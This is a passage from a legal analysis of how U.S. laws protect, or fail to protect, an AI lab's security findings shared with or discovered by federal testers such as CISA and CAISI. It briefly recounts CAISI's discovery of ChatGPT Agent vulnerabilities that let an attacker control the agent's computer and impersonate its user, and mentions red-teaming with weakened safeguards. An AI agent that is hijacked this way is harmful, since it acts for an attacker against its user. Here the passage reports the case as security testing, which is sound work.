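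Section 673(c), the broadest exception, preserves the ability of any government body or third party to obtain the same information "in a manner not covered by subsection (a)" and to use it "in any manner permitted by law". The NSA could discover Finding A through its own research, a regulator could demand the access records behind Finding B, and an employee could give the FBI the logs in Finding C. The limits on PCII would not apply to that material. A 2012 amendment specifies that permitted uses of independently obtained information include disclosures under the federal whistleblower law.

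A regulator may not use the lab's submission to decide what to demand, because Part 29 prohibits even indirect use for collateral regulatory purposes. But a regulator who already had reason to ask about access to the weights could still ask, and the lab could not cite its submission to DHS as a reason to refuse.

A California appeals court considered a similar attempt to use the program to withhold information. In 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition requested Santa Clara County's digital base map under the state's public records law. The county had been selling the map, and the coalition estimated that the land parcel data alone would cost about $250,000. The county refused the request and later argued that DHS had validated the map as PCII. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (McAdams, 2009), the court held that the 2002 law protects information in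 the hands of a government that receives it, but does not change the status of the submitter's own copy. If it did, the county could have used its own map only for the narrow purposes the law permits. The court rejected the county's claim that the map was exempt from disclosure.

The court knew of no earlier case interpreting the provision. Its decision does not bind federal courts, and it did not address the limits on how federal officials may use PCII, which matter more to a lab. But CISA agrees with the court about submitters' copies and tells companies that the protections apply only to information the government holds.

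Part 29 complicates that view for civil lawsuits because its definition of direct use includes the use of copies "retained by the submitter". If a customer demanded the lab's copy of the assessment in discovery, the lab could cite that definition. The customer would answer that Section 673(c) lets third parties obtain the information in other ways, and that a regulation cannot override a statute. The lab should not assume that submitting a report will keep its own copy out of court.

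### How much companies use the program

Companies were slow to use the program. FCW's *Pondering private infrastructure data* (2004) reported that by July 2004 the office had received only 19 submissions, all in response to a request for specific information, and had rejected six. The total had reached 260 by January 2006, according to a press report circulated on the Information Security News mailing list. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) found that the office had trained about 750 users and urged DHS to encourage wider use. In 2024 CISA expected about 700 readers a year to register for the system that includes the digital library.

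Layoffs in October 2025 affected CISA's Infrastructure Security Division, which houses the PCII office, according to Government Executive (2025). By August 2026 the agency had lost nearly a third of its workforce, according to a letter released by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). AFCEA, a defense technology association, reported that the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut another 867 positions, leaving 2,865. CISA has also ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*).

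These staffing figures cover the whole agency or one division, so they do not show how many people review PCII submissions. A short-staffed office might take longer to validate a finding, although the lab's submission would be presumed protected in the meantime. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the number of users of the 2015 Act's automated system had also fallen, by 65 percent since 2020.

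### Choosing between PCII and the 2015 Act

A lab can use both programs for the same finding, but different rules would apply to each copy. If it emailed Finding A to CISA under the 2015 Act and also sent it to the PCII office, agencies could use the emailed copy for anything the 2015 Act permits. The PCII limits would not apply to that copy, because the government would have obtained it separately. Using both programs makes sense if the lab wants liability protection and a quick patch. A lab that cares more about limiting circulation should consider using PCII alone.

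| | PCII | The 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Nonpublic information about the security of critical infrastructure or protected systems, including full assessment reports | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, whether or not they concern critical infrastructure |
| **Channel** | The PCII Program Office or a designee, with an express statement and signed certification; the office must validate the submission | Any federal agency, but liability protection generally requires DHS's email, web form or automated system; no validation |
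| **Duration** | No expiry date; protection lasts unless the submitter gives it up or the office finds that the information was already public when submitted | In force until December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it; a survival clause keeps its rules in force for information obtained earlier |
| **Permitted use** | Infrastructure security, analysis, warning, recovery and other informational purposes; criminal investigations and prosecutions; other uses with the submitter's written consent | Cybersecurity purposes; identifying threats or vulnerabilities; responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm; protecting minors; pursuing certain crimes |

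## What happens to the protection when the 2015 Act lapses

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years. It has since let the Act lapse twice, and the Act will lapse again after December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. Findings that companies shared before a lapse keep their protection. A company that shares a finding during a lapse has none of the Act's protections unless Congress later restores them.

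### The lapses and extensions

The Act expired both times during a government shutdown, according to the law firm DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The main dates are:

- **September 30, 2025:** The original ten-year term ended.
- **November 12, 2025:** The spending law that reopened the government revived the Act until January 30, 2026.
- **January 30, 2026:** The Act expired again.
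- **February 3, 2026:** President Donald Trump signed another spending law, which extended the Act to September 30, 2026.
- **Early September 2026:** Congress passed a stopgap that moved the end date to December 11, 2026.

The autumn lapse lasted six weeks, and the February lapse only a few days. The latest temporary extension prevented another lapse because Congress passed it weeks before the September deadline.

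On December 6, Congress still faced the December 11 shutdown deadline, according to KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026). Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The administration had reportedly suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats preferred a date in February. But the Act has its own end date, so to keep it in force the stopgap would also need a clause extending it, as the earlier spending laws had.

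### Findings shared before a lapse

Section 1510(b) of the U.S. Code, the survival clause, protects findings that companies have already shared. Under this clause, "the provisions of this subchapter shall continue in effect" for any action that the Act authorized, and any information obtained through such an action, if the action occurred before the Act ceased to have effect.

The clause has no end date and preserves all of the Act's rules. Suppose the lab emailed Finding A, the flaw in the virtualization software, to CISA on September 29, 2025. An NSA analyst who opened the email in 2030 could still use it only for one of the Act's five permitted purposes. If the software's maker sued the lab in 2027 for sharing it, the lab could still ask the court to dismiss the case. The clause doesn't make the rules stricter, so uses that the Act permitted before a lapse remain permitted afterward.

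The survival clause would probably not cover new information that the lab sent CISA during a lapse, such as working attack code for Finding A, even though the lab had reported that flaw earlier. Resending the original email during the lapse would also be unwise, because the government could argue that the Act's limits did not apply to the second copy.

Findings that a lab collected before a lapse but had not yet shared are harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act authorizes companies to monitor their own systems or have another company do it. Suppose the assessors gathered the logs in Finding C through such monitoring on September 29, 2025, and the lab first sent them to CISA on October 15. The lab could argue that the logs were information obtained through an authorized action, so the Act's protections for sharing them continued too. The Act's wording gives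 this argument some support. But a lab should not rely on it, because it would let companies keep sharing old data under an expired law indefinitely, and a court might doubt that Congress intended that.

### Whether the extensions cover the gaps

Law firms have described the February 2026 extension differently. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the Act as renewed "retroactively from its original September 30, 2025 expiration". DWT describes two periods when the Act was not in force and does not mention any retroactive effect. During the 2025 shutdown, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill that would explicitly make the liability protections retroactive, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Congress has not passed that bill.

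The wording of the amended statute favors Wiley Rein's view. Section 1510(a), as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§1510 Effective Period* (2026), makes the Act effective "during the period beginning on December 18, 2015 and ending on September 30, 2026". This is a single period, with no exception for October 2025 or February 2026. The notes to the section show that the February law replaced the original end date of September 30, 2025, and they list no separate starting date for the extension.

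The November 2025 law similarly substituted January 30, 2026 for the end date and left the rest of the Act intact, according to Fein, a lawyer at Covington. The substitution seems to have been temporary, since the original date was still in the statute when the February law replaced that date.

The best reading is therefore that both gaps are now covered. DWT's account is still accurate for a company deciding what to do on October 15, 2025, when the Act had expired and nobody knew whether Congress would revive it.

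A court could still disagree about lawsuits. Courts generally presume that Congress does not take away existing legal claims retroactively unless it says so clearly. Suppose the lab shared Finding A on October 15, 2025, the finding was wrong, and the software's maker lost customers because of it. Any resulting claim arose during the lapse, when the Act was not there to block it. The maker would argue that moving an end date is too indirect a way to cancel the claim, and that Peters's bill shows what a clear provision looks like. The lab would reply that a continuous period is clear enough, and that a bill Congress never passed is poor evidence of what a different law means. The lab has the better argument, but the outcome is uncertain.

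The presumption should matter less for the use restriction, because that restriction limits what agencies may do and does not cancel anyone's claim for damages. But a retroactive law cannot undo what happened during the gap. If an agency lawfully released Finding B to a journalist in October 2025, the information is public. If an official used the finding for a purpose the Act does not list, a court would be reluctant to punish conduct that was lawful at the time.

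### The same finding on four dates

Suppose that the lab emails Finding A to CISA and follows all of the Act's steps. Its protection depends on the date.

| Date shared | Was the Act in force that day? | Protection under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Yes | Full protection, which the survival clause preserves after any lapse |
| October 15, 2025 | No | Probably full protection now, although the software's maker could dispute the liability protection |
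| February 1, 2026 | No | The same as for October 15, after a much shorter period without protection |
| December 12, 2026 | No, unless Congress extends the Act in time | None if the Act has lapsed, unless a later extension covers that day |

The finding shared on October 15 went at least four weeks without the Act's protections, and the one shared on February 1 went two days without them. If the Act lapses again on December 11, the survival clause should preserve the protection of both, provided the amended statute is read to mean that the Act authorized the sharing on October 15 and February 1. Protection for the finding shared on September 29 does not depend on that reading, because the Act was plainly in force that day.

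A lab that shared on December 12 would be relying on Congress to pass a later law that covered that day. If Congress again changed only the end date, the new period would probably include December 12. But Congress could also choose a new starting date, change the protections or not renew the Act. A lab could reasonably wait to ask for advice on Finding B, which it can correct itself. Waiting is riskier with Finding A, because attackers may discover the flaw before anyone repairs it.

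### What a lab can rely on during a gap

CISA's channels may keep working after the legal protections end. The Congressional Research Service notes that DHS was developing its automated sharing system under other authority before Congress passed the Act, so a lapse may not affect the system's technical capabilities. A lab with an automated connection could therefore keep sending indicators without noticing that the law had changed. Such a lab should decide before December 11 whether to disconnect if the Act expires.

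DWT advises companies to review their information-sharing agreements and look for other legal grounds for sharing. A lab has several options, but none replaces the whole Act.

The lab could still submit Finding A to the PCII Program Office because the PCII program has no expiry date. Findings B and C might not qualify, and PCII would not replace the Act's liability protection or cover information that companies exchange with each other.

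**Contracts.** Before sharing Finding B, the lab could ask an agency to agree in writing to use the information only to give advice. The lab would need to confirm that the signing official has authority to bind the agency. For Finding A, the lab could ask the software's maker to keep the report confidential and promise not to sue over errors in it. Neither agreement would bind anyone else. A customer whose data appeared in the report could still sue, and a contract between competitors cannot exempt them from antitrust law.

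FOIA's Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act still apply during a lapse, but they restrict only disclosure. They would not stop a regulator that received Finding B from using it against the lab.

The lab could still report Finding C to the FBI as a suspected crime, but its lawyers would first have to check whether each relevant privacy law allowed it to disclose the employee's messages. The Act's override of those laws, which *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes as critical to companies' willingness to share, would no longer apply. The lawyers should also withhold confidential legal advice, because the Act would no longer prevent the lab from losing privilege by sharing it.

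### Whether companies stopped sharing

The most serious forecasts have not come true so far. The Congressional Research Service warned in May 2026 that without the Act, companies' ability to exchange threat information and the market for cybersecurity services might collapse. Industry groups and federal cyber officials also warned that a lapse could discourage companies from reporting breaches and threats, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026).

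Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which member companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that by October 2026 he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term extension of the Act. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more, and that the dispute had distracted from other cybersecurity policy.

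Daniel's observation deserves some weight, because he wants Congress to renew the Act and had no obvious reason to play down the damage. But the Act was in force for most of the year he described, and his members had already chosen to exchange information. An AI lab deciding whether to send its first finding to CISA is more like the newcomers he thinks may have stayed away.

His account also does not show how companies would respond to a permanent expiry, because the gaps were short and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act. The Congressional Research Service was considering what might happen if Congress did not renew it.

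Other evidence makes it hard to isolate the law's effect. The 65 percent fall in users of the automated system since 2020, reported by the DHS Inspector General, came largely while the Act was in force. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he blamed on lower staffing and funding. A company might share less because it gets less in return, even when its legal protections haven't changed.

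Supporters of renewal also point to successful cooperation under the Act. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. An FBI official quoted in the article credits the telecommunications companies with inviting in the bureau's technical teams. This suggests that voluntary cooperation was valuable, but it does not show whether the companies would have cooperated without the Act.

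### Why Congress has not passed a long-term renewal

A long-term extension has support in both parties. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Paul says he will support one if Congress adopts his free speech amendment. He told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal for the government to try to restrict speech by sending the FBI to threaten social media companies.

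Paul's complaint is mainly about the agency CISA and its efforts under President Joe Biden to influence how social media companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed on free speech and said it had ended anyway, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the law. He told Roll Call that Paul "continues to be the impediment".

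The Trump administration has asked Congress for a straightforward extension and says it has already cracked down on the agency's work on disinformation. Paul could argue that a must-pass renewal is his best chance to restrict the agency. As he describes it, his amendment would limit pressure on social media companies. It would not narrow what the NSA or a prosecutor may do with a lab's finding.

Supporters have tried to get around Paul's committee through the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House version for fiscal 2027 would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks. On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and associations for aviation, telecommunications and technology companies, asked the lawmakers negotiating the final bill to include the extension. They argued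 that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information faster, and that companies will do so only if they are sure of their legal position.

A Government Accountability Office report on AI and cybersecurity also records experts' support for long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The article criticizes the report for omitting both lapses and the December deadline.

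The dispute may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses the chair. Peters is retiring, so another Democrat will lead the committee. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat, co-sponsored one of Peters's renewal bills. Paul could still object to quick passage, as any senator can.

### What the renewal bills would change

Most of the proposals would keep the Act's existing rules. Roll Call describes three bills that would extend it through 2035:

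- **Peters's first bill** would make no other changes.
- **Peters's second bill** would have restored liability protection for the period of the lapse and renamed the law the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act.
- **A House bill from Representative Andrew Garbarino**, a New York Republican, would make "select changes" and also rename the law. The House Homeland Security Committee approved it unanimously in 2025, but by October 2026 the full House had not voted on it.

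Neither the changes Roll Call describes in Peters's bills nor the extension in the House defense bill would add a definition of AI or alter the five permitted purposes. Roll Call does not list the changes in Garbarino's bill, so if that bill advances, a lab should compare the bill's definitions and permitted uses with current law.

Daniel would prefer a medium-term extension of the current Act, followed by a revision for AI. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he wants Congress to add distillation attacks to them. That could help a lab that discovers someone copying its model through ordinary consumer accounts, since the current definitions may not cover such copying.

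Under a broader definition, more reports from labs would qualify as cyber threat indicators and gain the Act's protections, but they would also fall under the rules that send indicators to seven federal entities, including the Defense Department. Unless Congress also narrowed the permitted purposes, labs could share more kinds of information under the Act without gaining any more control over how agencies used it.

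## Findings the government makes itself when it tests an AI lab

The 2015 Act and the PCII program both protect information that a company gives the government. When government testers discover a weakness in a lab themselves, the lab has given them only access, so neither clearly limits what they may do with the finding, and permanently renewing the Act would not change that.

### Why the two laws may not apply

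The 2015 Act's list of permitted uses covers indicators "provided to the Federal Government under this subchapter". The PCII protections cover voluntarily submitted information. Suppose engineers from CISA and the NSA attack the lab's network for two weeks with its permission. They use Finding A, the flaw in the virtualization software, to escape from a virtual machine. They then come across Finding B when an ordinary employee's account opens the files that hold the weights. Both agencies know about both weaknesses before the lab does.

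The lab could argue that it provided the findings by opening its systems to the testers. That argument is stronger for Finding B, because the testers learned of it from the lab's own settings. It is weak for Finding A, which the testers could have discovered on any copy of the software. The government would reply that the lab could not have provided information it didn't have.

If the lab wrote up the findings and emailed them to CISA after the test, the 2015 Act would protect the email but not the testers' own notes, because both laws leave the government free to use information that it obtained lawfully in another way. But documents that the lab hands over before the test, such as a network plan, keep whatever protection they qualify for if the lab submits them through the proper channel.

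The government's own findings are also less certain to stay secret. FOIA's Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information only if an agency obtained it "from a person", which excludes information that the agency generated. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to apply the exemption to records of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, because the Fed had created the information itself by deciding to lend. Parts of a test report that repeat what the lab told the testers might still qualify. An agency could also classify the report and withhold it under a different exemption, but the lab cannot require the agency to do so.

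### What could fill the gap

**Categorical PCII status** is the only candidate that already includes a restriction on use. Under Part 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, information counts as validated on receipt if it falls in a category that the PCII program manager has declared protected. CISA has in the past offered PCII protection for some of its assessments, including the Cyber Resilience Review, which consists mainly of interviews. If a category covered CISA's penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), a regulator could not use Finding B to fine the lab.

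The lab would still have to supply the express statement, and its systems would have to count as critical infrastructure or protected systems. Part 29 does not list the categories that qualify, so the lab should ask CISA in writing, before the test, whether its service falls within one and which official will receive the results as a designee. Someone might later argue that the protection covers only the final report, not the testers' notes. That argument is weak for notes taken by CISA's own staff, because excluding them would defeat the purpose of protecting a CISA assessment, but it is stronger for notes taken by a visiting engineer from another agency.

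Before a penetration test, the testers and the system's owner sign a document called the **rules of engagement**. It normally lists the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may use, the dates of the test and the person to call if something breaks. Legally, it serves mainly to record the owner's consent, but it can also restrict what happens to the results. A promise not to name the lab in published statistics restricts only disclosure. Restricting use requires a different promise, such as one to use the results only to advise the lab. Either promise would bind CISA if CISA signed it, but might not bind the NSA or the FBI.

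Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) allow a federal research institution and a company to work together and share the results. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7)(A), the institution may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company. Subparagraph (B) comes closer to protecting the government's own findings, because it covers information that the joint work produces. If that information would have been confidential had the company supplied it, the institution may withhold it, including from FOIA requests, for up to five years.

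Finding B fits that description well if the test counts as research and not as a routine inspection. But the institution "may" protect the information and does not have to. The paragraph also does not restrict use, so an official who received Finding B lawfully could use it in a contract negotiation without violating either subparagraph, unless the agreement itself prohibited that.

**Nondisclosure agreements** can limit use as well as disclosure. Many allow the recipient to use confidential information only for a stated purpose, and an agency can agree to the same term. A standard definition of confidential information covers what one party discloses to the other, which would leave out anything the testers discover themselves, so the agreement should expressly include their results. No agreement can remove an agency's duties under FOIA or federal employees' legal right to report wrongdoing.

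The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, covers information about a company's operations that officials learn through "any examination or investigation". It therefore applies to Finding B even if the government discovered it. An official who breaks the Act faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. But the Act restricts only disclosure, and another law may authorize sharing the information with a second agency. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

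**The Defense Department's program for its contractors**, under 32 CFR Part 236, combines compulsory incident reports with voluntary exchanges of threat information. A lab without a suitable defense contract cannot join. The rule restricts the release of information that identifies a contractor or reveals its proprietary details, but it permits any lawful government use of information created by or for the department. If a Defense Department team discovered Finding B, Part 236 would give the lab some protection against public release of the finding but almost none against the government's use of it.

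| Arrangement | Does it cover what testers discover? | Does it limit use? |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical PCII status | Yes, if CISA has declared the category and the lab's systems qualify | Yes, with an exception for criminal cases |
| Rules of engagement | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| CRADA | Yes, for up to five years, if the federal institution chooses to protect it | Not unless the agreement adds a limit |
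| Nondisclosure agreement | Only if it includes the testers' results | Only if it restricts the purpose |
| Trade Secrets Act | Yes | No |
| 32 CFR Part 236 | Possibly, for eligible defense contractors | Hardly at all |

### CAISI's agreements with AI developers

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers. It announced those with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and those with Google, Microsoft, and xAI on May 5, 2026. CAISI has renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

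The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its role is much the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the agreements as voluntary and assigns the center to lead unclassified evaluations. It also calls for the center to coordinate with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

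The legal form of the agreements affects what protection they offer. In 2024 NIST called its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, a term often used for a statement of intentions rather than a binding contract. Its 2026 announcement refers only to "agreements". NIST says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the nonprofit OpenMined, but that does not show that the developers have CRADAs too. A developer without one cannot rely on 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7) to keep CAISI's discoveries confidential.

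CAISI does not test alone. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members of the interagency group that supports its work, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
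- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. NIST does not name the newer ones, so a developer cannot tell from the announcement whether the FBI has joined. Members also carry out joint red-teaming exercises. An NSA employee could therefore be present when the testers discover a flaw, and the NSA would then know about it without anyone passing it on.

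NIST has said little about what happens to the findings, and in its announcement it mentions no limit on how agencies may use them. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. Understanding capabilities and competition goes beyond helping a developer fix its product. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

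Executive Order 14409 comes closer to promising a use restriction. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order makes that access subject to appropriate "use, and nondisclosure requirements", among other protections. The word "use" suggests a developer could ask for a restriction on use as well as disclosure. But the order does not say what the restriction should be, and it attaches the requirements to model access without mentioning weaknesses that testers discover during that access.

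The administration finalized the details of its voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August 2026. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official did not immediately explain how the government would report the results. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Developers may also learn little about their own results. The order calls for a classified assessment process and requires officials to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". It also sets no deadlines for responding to developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

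These tests measure what a model can do, not how well the lab guards the model's weights, so they are unlikely to reveal Finding B but could reveal Finding A. A model that is good at hacking might discover a new flaw in the virtualization software during a test on government computers. Although the lab built the model, it would not be the source of the information about the flaw and might never learn of it. Officials would then have to decide whether to tell the software's maker, a decision that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers.

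A developer also has reason to get any assurances in writing, because the people at CAISI keep changing. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center hired and fired one director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. Two former officials said that the White House had also become involved and that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. That office might give little weight to a verbal promise a director made months earlier.

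The center has also stopped publishing its research. Developers that want their weaknesses kept quiet may welcome this, but outsiders have less evidence of how the government handles what it finds.

### The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent

In one published case, the arrangement worked as developers would hope. In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

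CAISI initially thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about 50 percent of the time. CAISI immediately reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day.

OpenAI's quick repair protected it better than most legal promises could have, since a flaw that no longer works is of little use to anyone. OpenAI controlled the product, so it could repair every user's version at once. Finding A would take longer to fix, because neither the lab nor CAISI could patch the virtualization software, and its maker might need weeks. Some organizations would then be slow to install the patch, so officials would have much longer to consider other uses for the flaw.

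OpenAI's account describes how the vulnerabilities were found and fixed, but not which other agencies learned of them, whether CAISI kept the attack code, or what terms governed such sharing and retention. The case is good evidence that CAISI will promptly report a flaw in an American company's product, but not that the government's use of such findings is restricted.

According to the same account, the UK AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and models with some protections removed. American limits on federal agencies do not bind the British government, so a lab that invites both governments to test its models needs separate terms with each. It should also ask whether the two may exchange results.

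### CISA's playbook and the planned information-sharing center

CISA has published instructions for reporting weaknesses in AI systems, but they are written mainly for companies and other partners that bring information to the agency. The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, draws on two 2024 exercises held by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook has checklists of the details to include when reporting an AI-related incident or vulnerability, and it explains how CISA may analyze the report and coordinate a response.

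The playbook relies on the protections in the 2015 Act and, because it is guidance, cannot add to them. It encourages companies to mark reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels for how widely recipients may share information. A red label on Finding B would mean that recipients should not share it further. The labels are not legally binding, and they do not limit how the first recipient uses the information.

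The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to circulate warnings about threats to AI across critical infrastructure. DHS would lead the center, working with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. The plan also called on agencies to tell companies, where appropriate, about AI vulnerabilities the agencies already knew of. That would include weaknesses the government discovered itself, but agencies would decide when sharing was appropriate.

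The plan set no opening date for the center. Executive Order 14409, which created the clearinghouse for software flaws in June 2026, did not mention the center. A lab should confirm that the center exists and accepts reports before including it in a plan for handling a finding.

If the center does operate, it could help with PCII submissions. Part 29 allows an information-sharing organization to submit information on behalf of its members, and the protection also covers the identity of the company it represents. A lab could use that route for its own finding, but it would not help with a finding that a government team had already made.

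### If testing becomes compulsory

A lab that is free to refuse a test can insist on acceptable terms first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would remove much of that freedom. The proposal has five parts: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. In an earlier essay, he compared advanced models to airplanes and argued that they should have to pass technical tests, and that their release should be blocked or reversed if they fall short of high safety standards.

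Current policy is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorizes a compulsory licensing or approval system. If Congress passed a law like the one Amodei wants, each existing protection would change in a different way.

Information can qualify as PCII only if DHS did not compel its submission. If the law gave CISA, a DHS agency, the power to demand test results, those results could not become PCII. If the law instead gave that power to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, the lab could still send DHS a protected copy, but Commerce officials would use their own unprotected copy.

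The 2015 Act would probably not apply either. It gives no agency the power to demand information, so an agency would have to demand the results under another statute. The government could then argue that the lab had provided them under that statute, not the 2015 Act.

Whether the company was compelled to allow the test would matter less for public disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act covers what officials learn from an examination even if the company did not agree to the examination. FOIA Exemption 4 can also cover information that a company had to hand over. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court applied the exemption to commercial information that the owner customarily and actually keeps private, at least when the government has promised confidentiality. Neither the Act nor the exemption limits how the government itself uses the information.

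Compulsory testing would weaken contractual limits the most. Today a lab can refuse to open its network until CISA or CAISI accepts a clause limiting how the agency uses what it finds. If testing were compulsory, the agency could proceed without the clause. The lab could still ask for one, but any dependable limit would have to be in the statute or its implementing regulations.

Who carried out the tests would also matter. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a different proposal, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release. That proposal relies on private assessors, who would have to build an industry from scratch. The institute suggested that government-run assessments could be faster while there are only about five leading labs. But they would also offer less confidentiality, because government assessors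 know a finding as soon as they make it, whereas a private assessor's findings reach an agency only when someone reports them, and the law can set conditions on that report.

Embedded evaluators raise the same issue over a longer period. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Someone with that access for a year could discover far more than a team that visits for two weeks, including conduct by individual employees like the conduct in Finding C. If the evaluators worked for the government, the lab would not make a separate choice to share what they had seen.

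Congress combined compulsory reporting with limits on use in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The Act provides for mandatory reports of serious incidents to CISA, restricts federal use of those reports to a list of purposes much like the one in the 2015 Act, exempts them from FOIA and prevents lawsuits based on the act of reporting. These protections cover what a company reports, so if Congress copied them unchanged into a law on AI testing, they would not cover weaknesses that government inspectors discovered themselves.

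## Use of shared findings by prosecutors and regulators

Both laws let prosecutors use shared findings. The 2015 Act limits that use to certain crimes, while the PCII program allows it for any crime but restricts regulators and civil litigants more tightly. A lab therefore has reason to prefer PCII if it worries mainly about regulators, and the 2015 Act if it worries about its own criminal exposure.

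### The crimes that each law covers

Section 1504(d)(5)(A) of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title lists five permitted purposes, the last three of which concern physical harm, economic harm and crime.

Clause (iii) lets officials respond to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The threat need not involve a computer, so the FBI could act on a shared log that showed someone planning to poison a reservoir. The Act does not define "specific". A general fear that a stolen AI model might help somebody build a weapon probably falls short, but a message in which someone buying the model describes such a plan would probably be enough.

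Clause (iv) allows officials to use shared information to prevent or prosecute serious threats to minors, including sexual exploitation. None of the lab's three findings involves a child, though logs from a hijacked account could.

Clause (v) lets officials investigate and prosecute any offense "arising out of" a threat described in clause (iii). It also covers the offenses in three parts of the federal criminal code:

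- sections 1028 to 1030, on identity fraud, misuse of card numbers and passwords, and computer hacking
- chapter 37, on espionage
- chapter 90, on theft of trade secrets, including theft that benefits a foreign government

Title 6, section 673(a)(1)(D) of the U.S. Code allows federal officials to use information submitted as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) "in furtherance of an investigation or the prosecution of a criminal act", without limiting which crimes qualify. The crime could be tax evasion, illegal dumping or lying to an investigator, and need not involve computers or infrastructure.

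In the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 29 allows disclosure for a criminal case that federal, state, local or foreign authorities are pursuing, as long as a federal law enforcement official coordinates the disclosure. A federal employee who makes such a disclosure must notify the PCII program in writing at the same time.

### The employee in Finding C

Both laws allow the FBI to use Finding C against the employee. Copying model weights for an outside buyer looks like theft of trade secrets, and could be economic espionage if the employee knew it would benefit a foreign government. Both offenses are in chapter 90. Clause (v) covers investigations as well as trials, so the FBI may use the logs even though they do not yet prove a theft.

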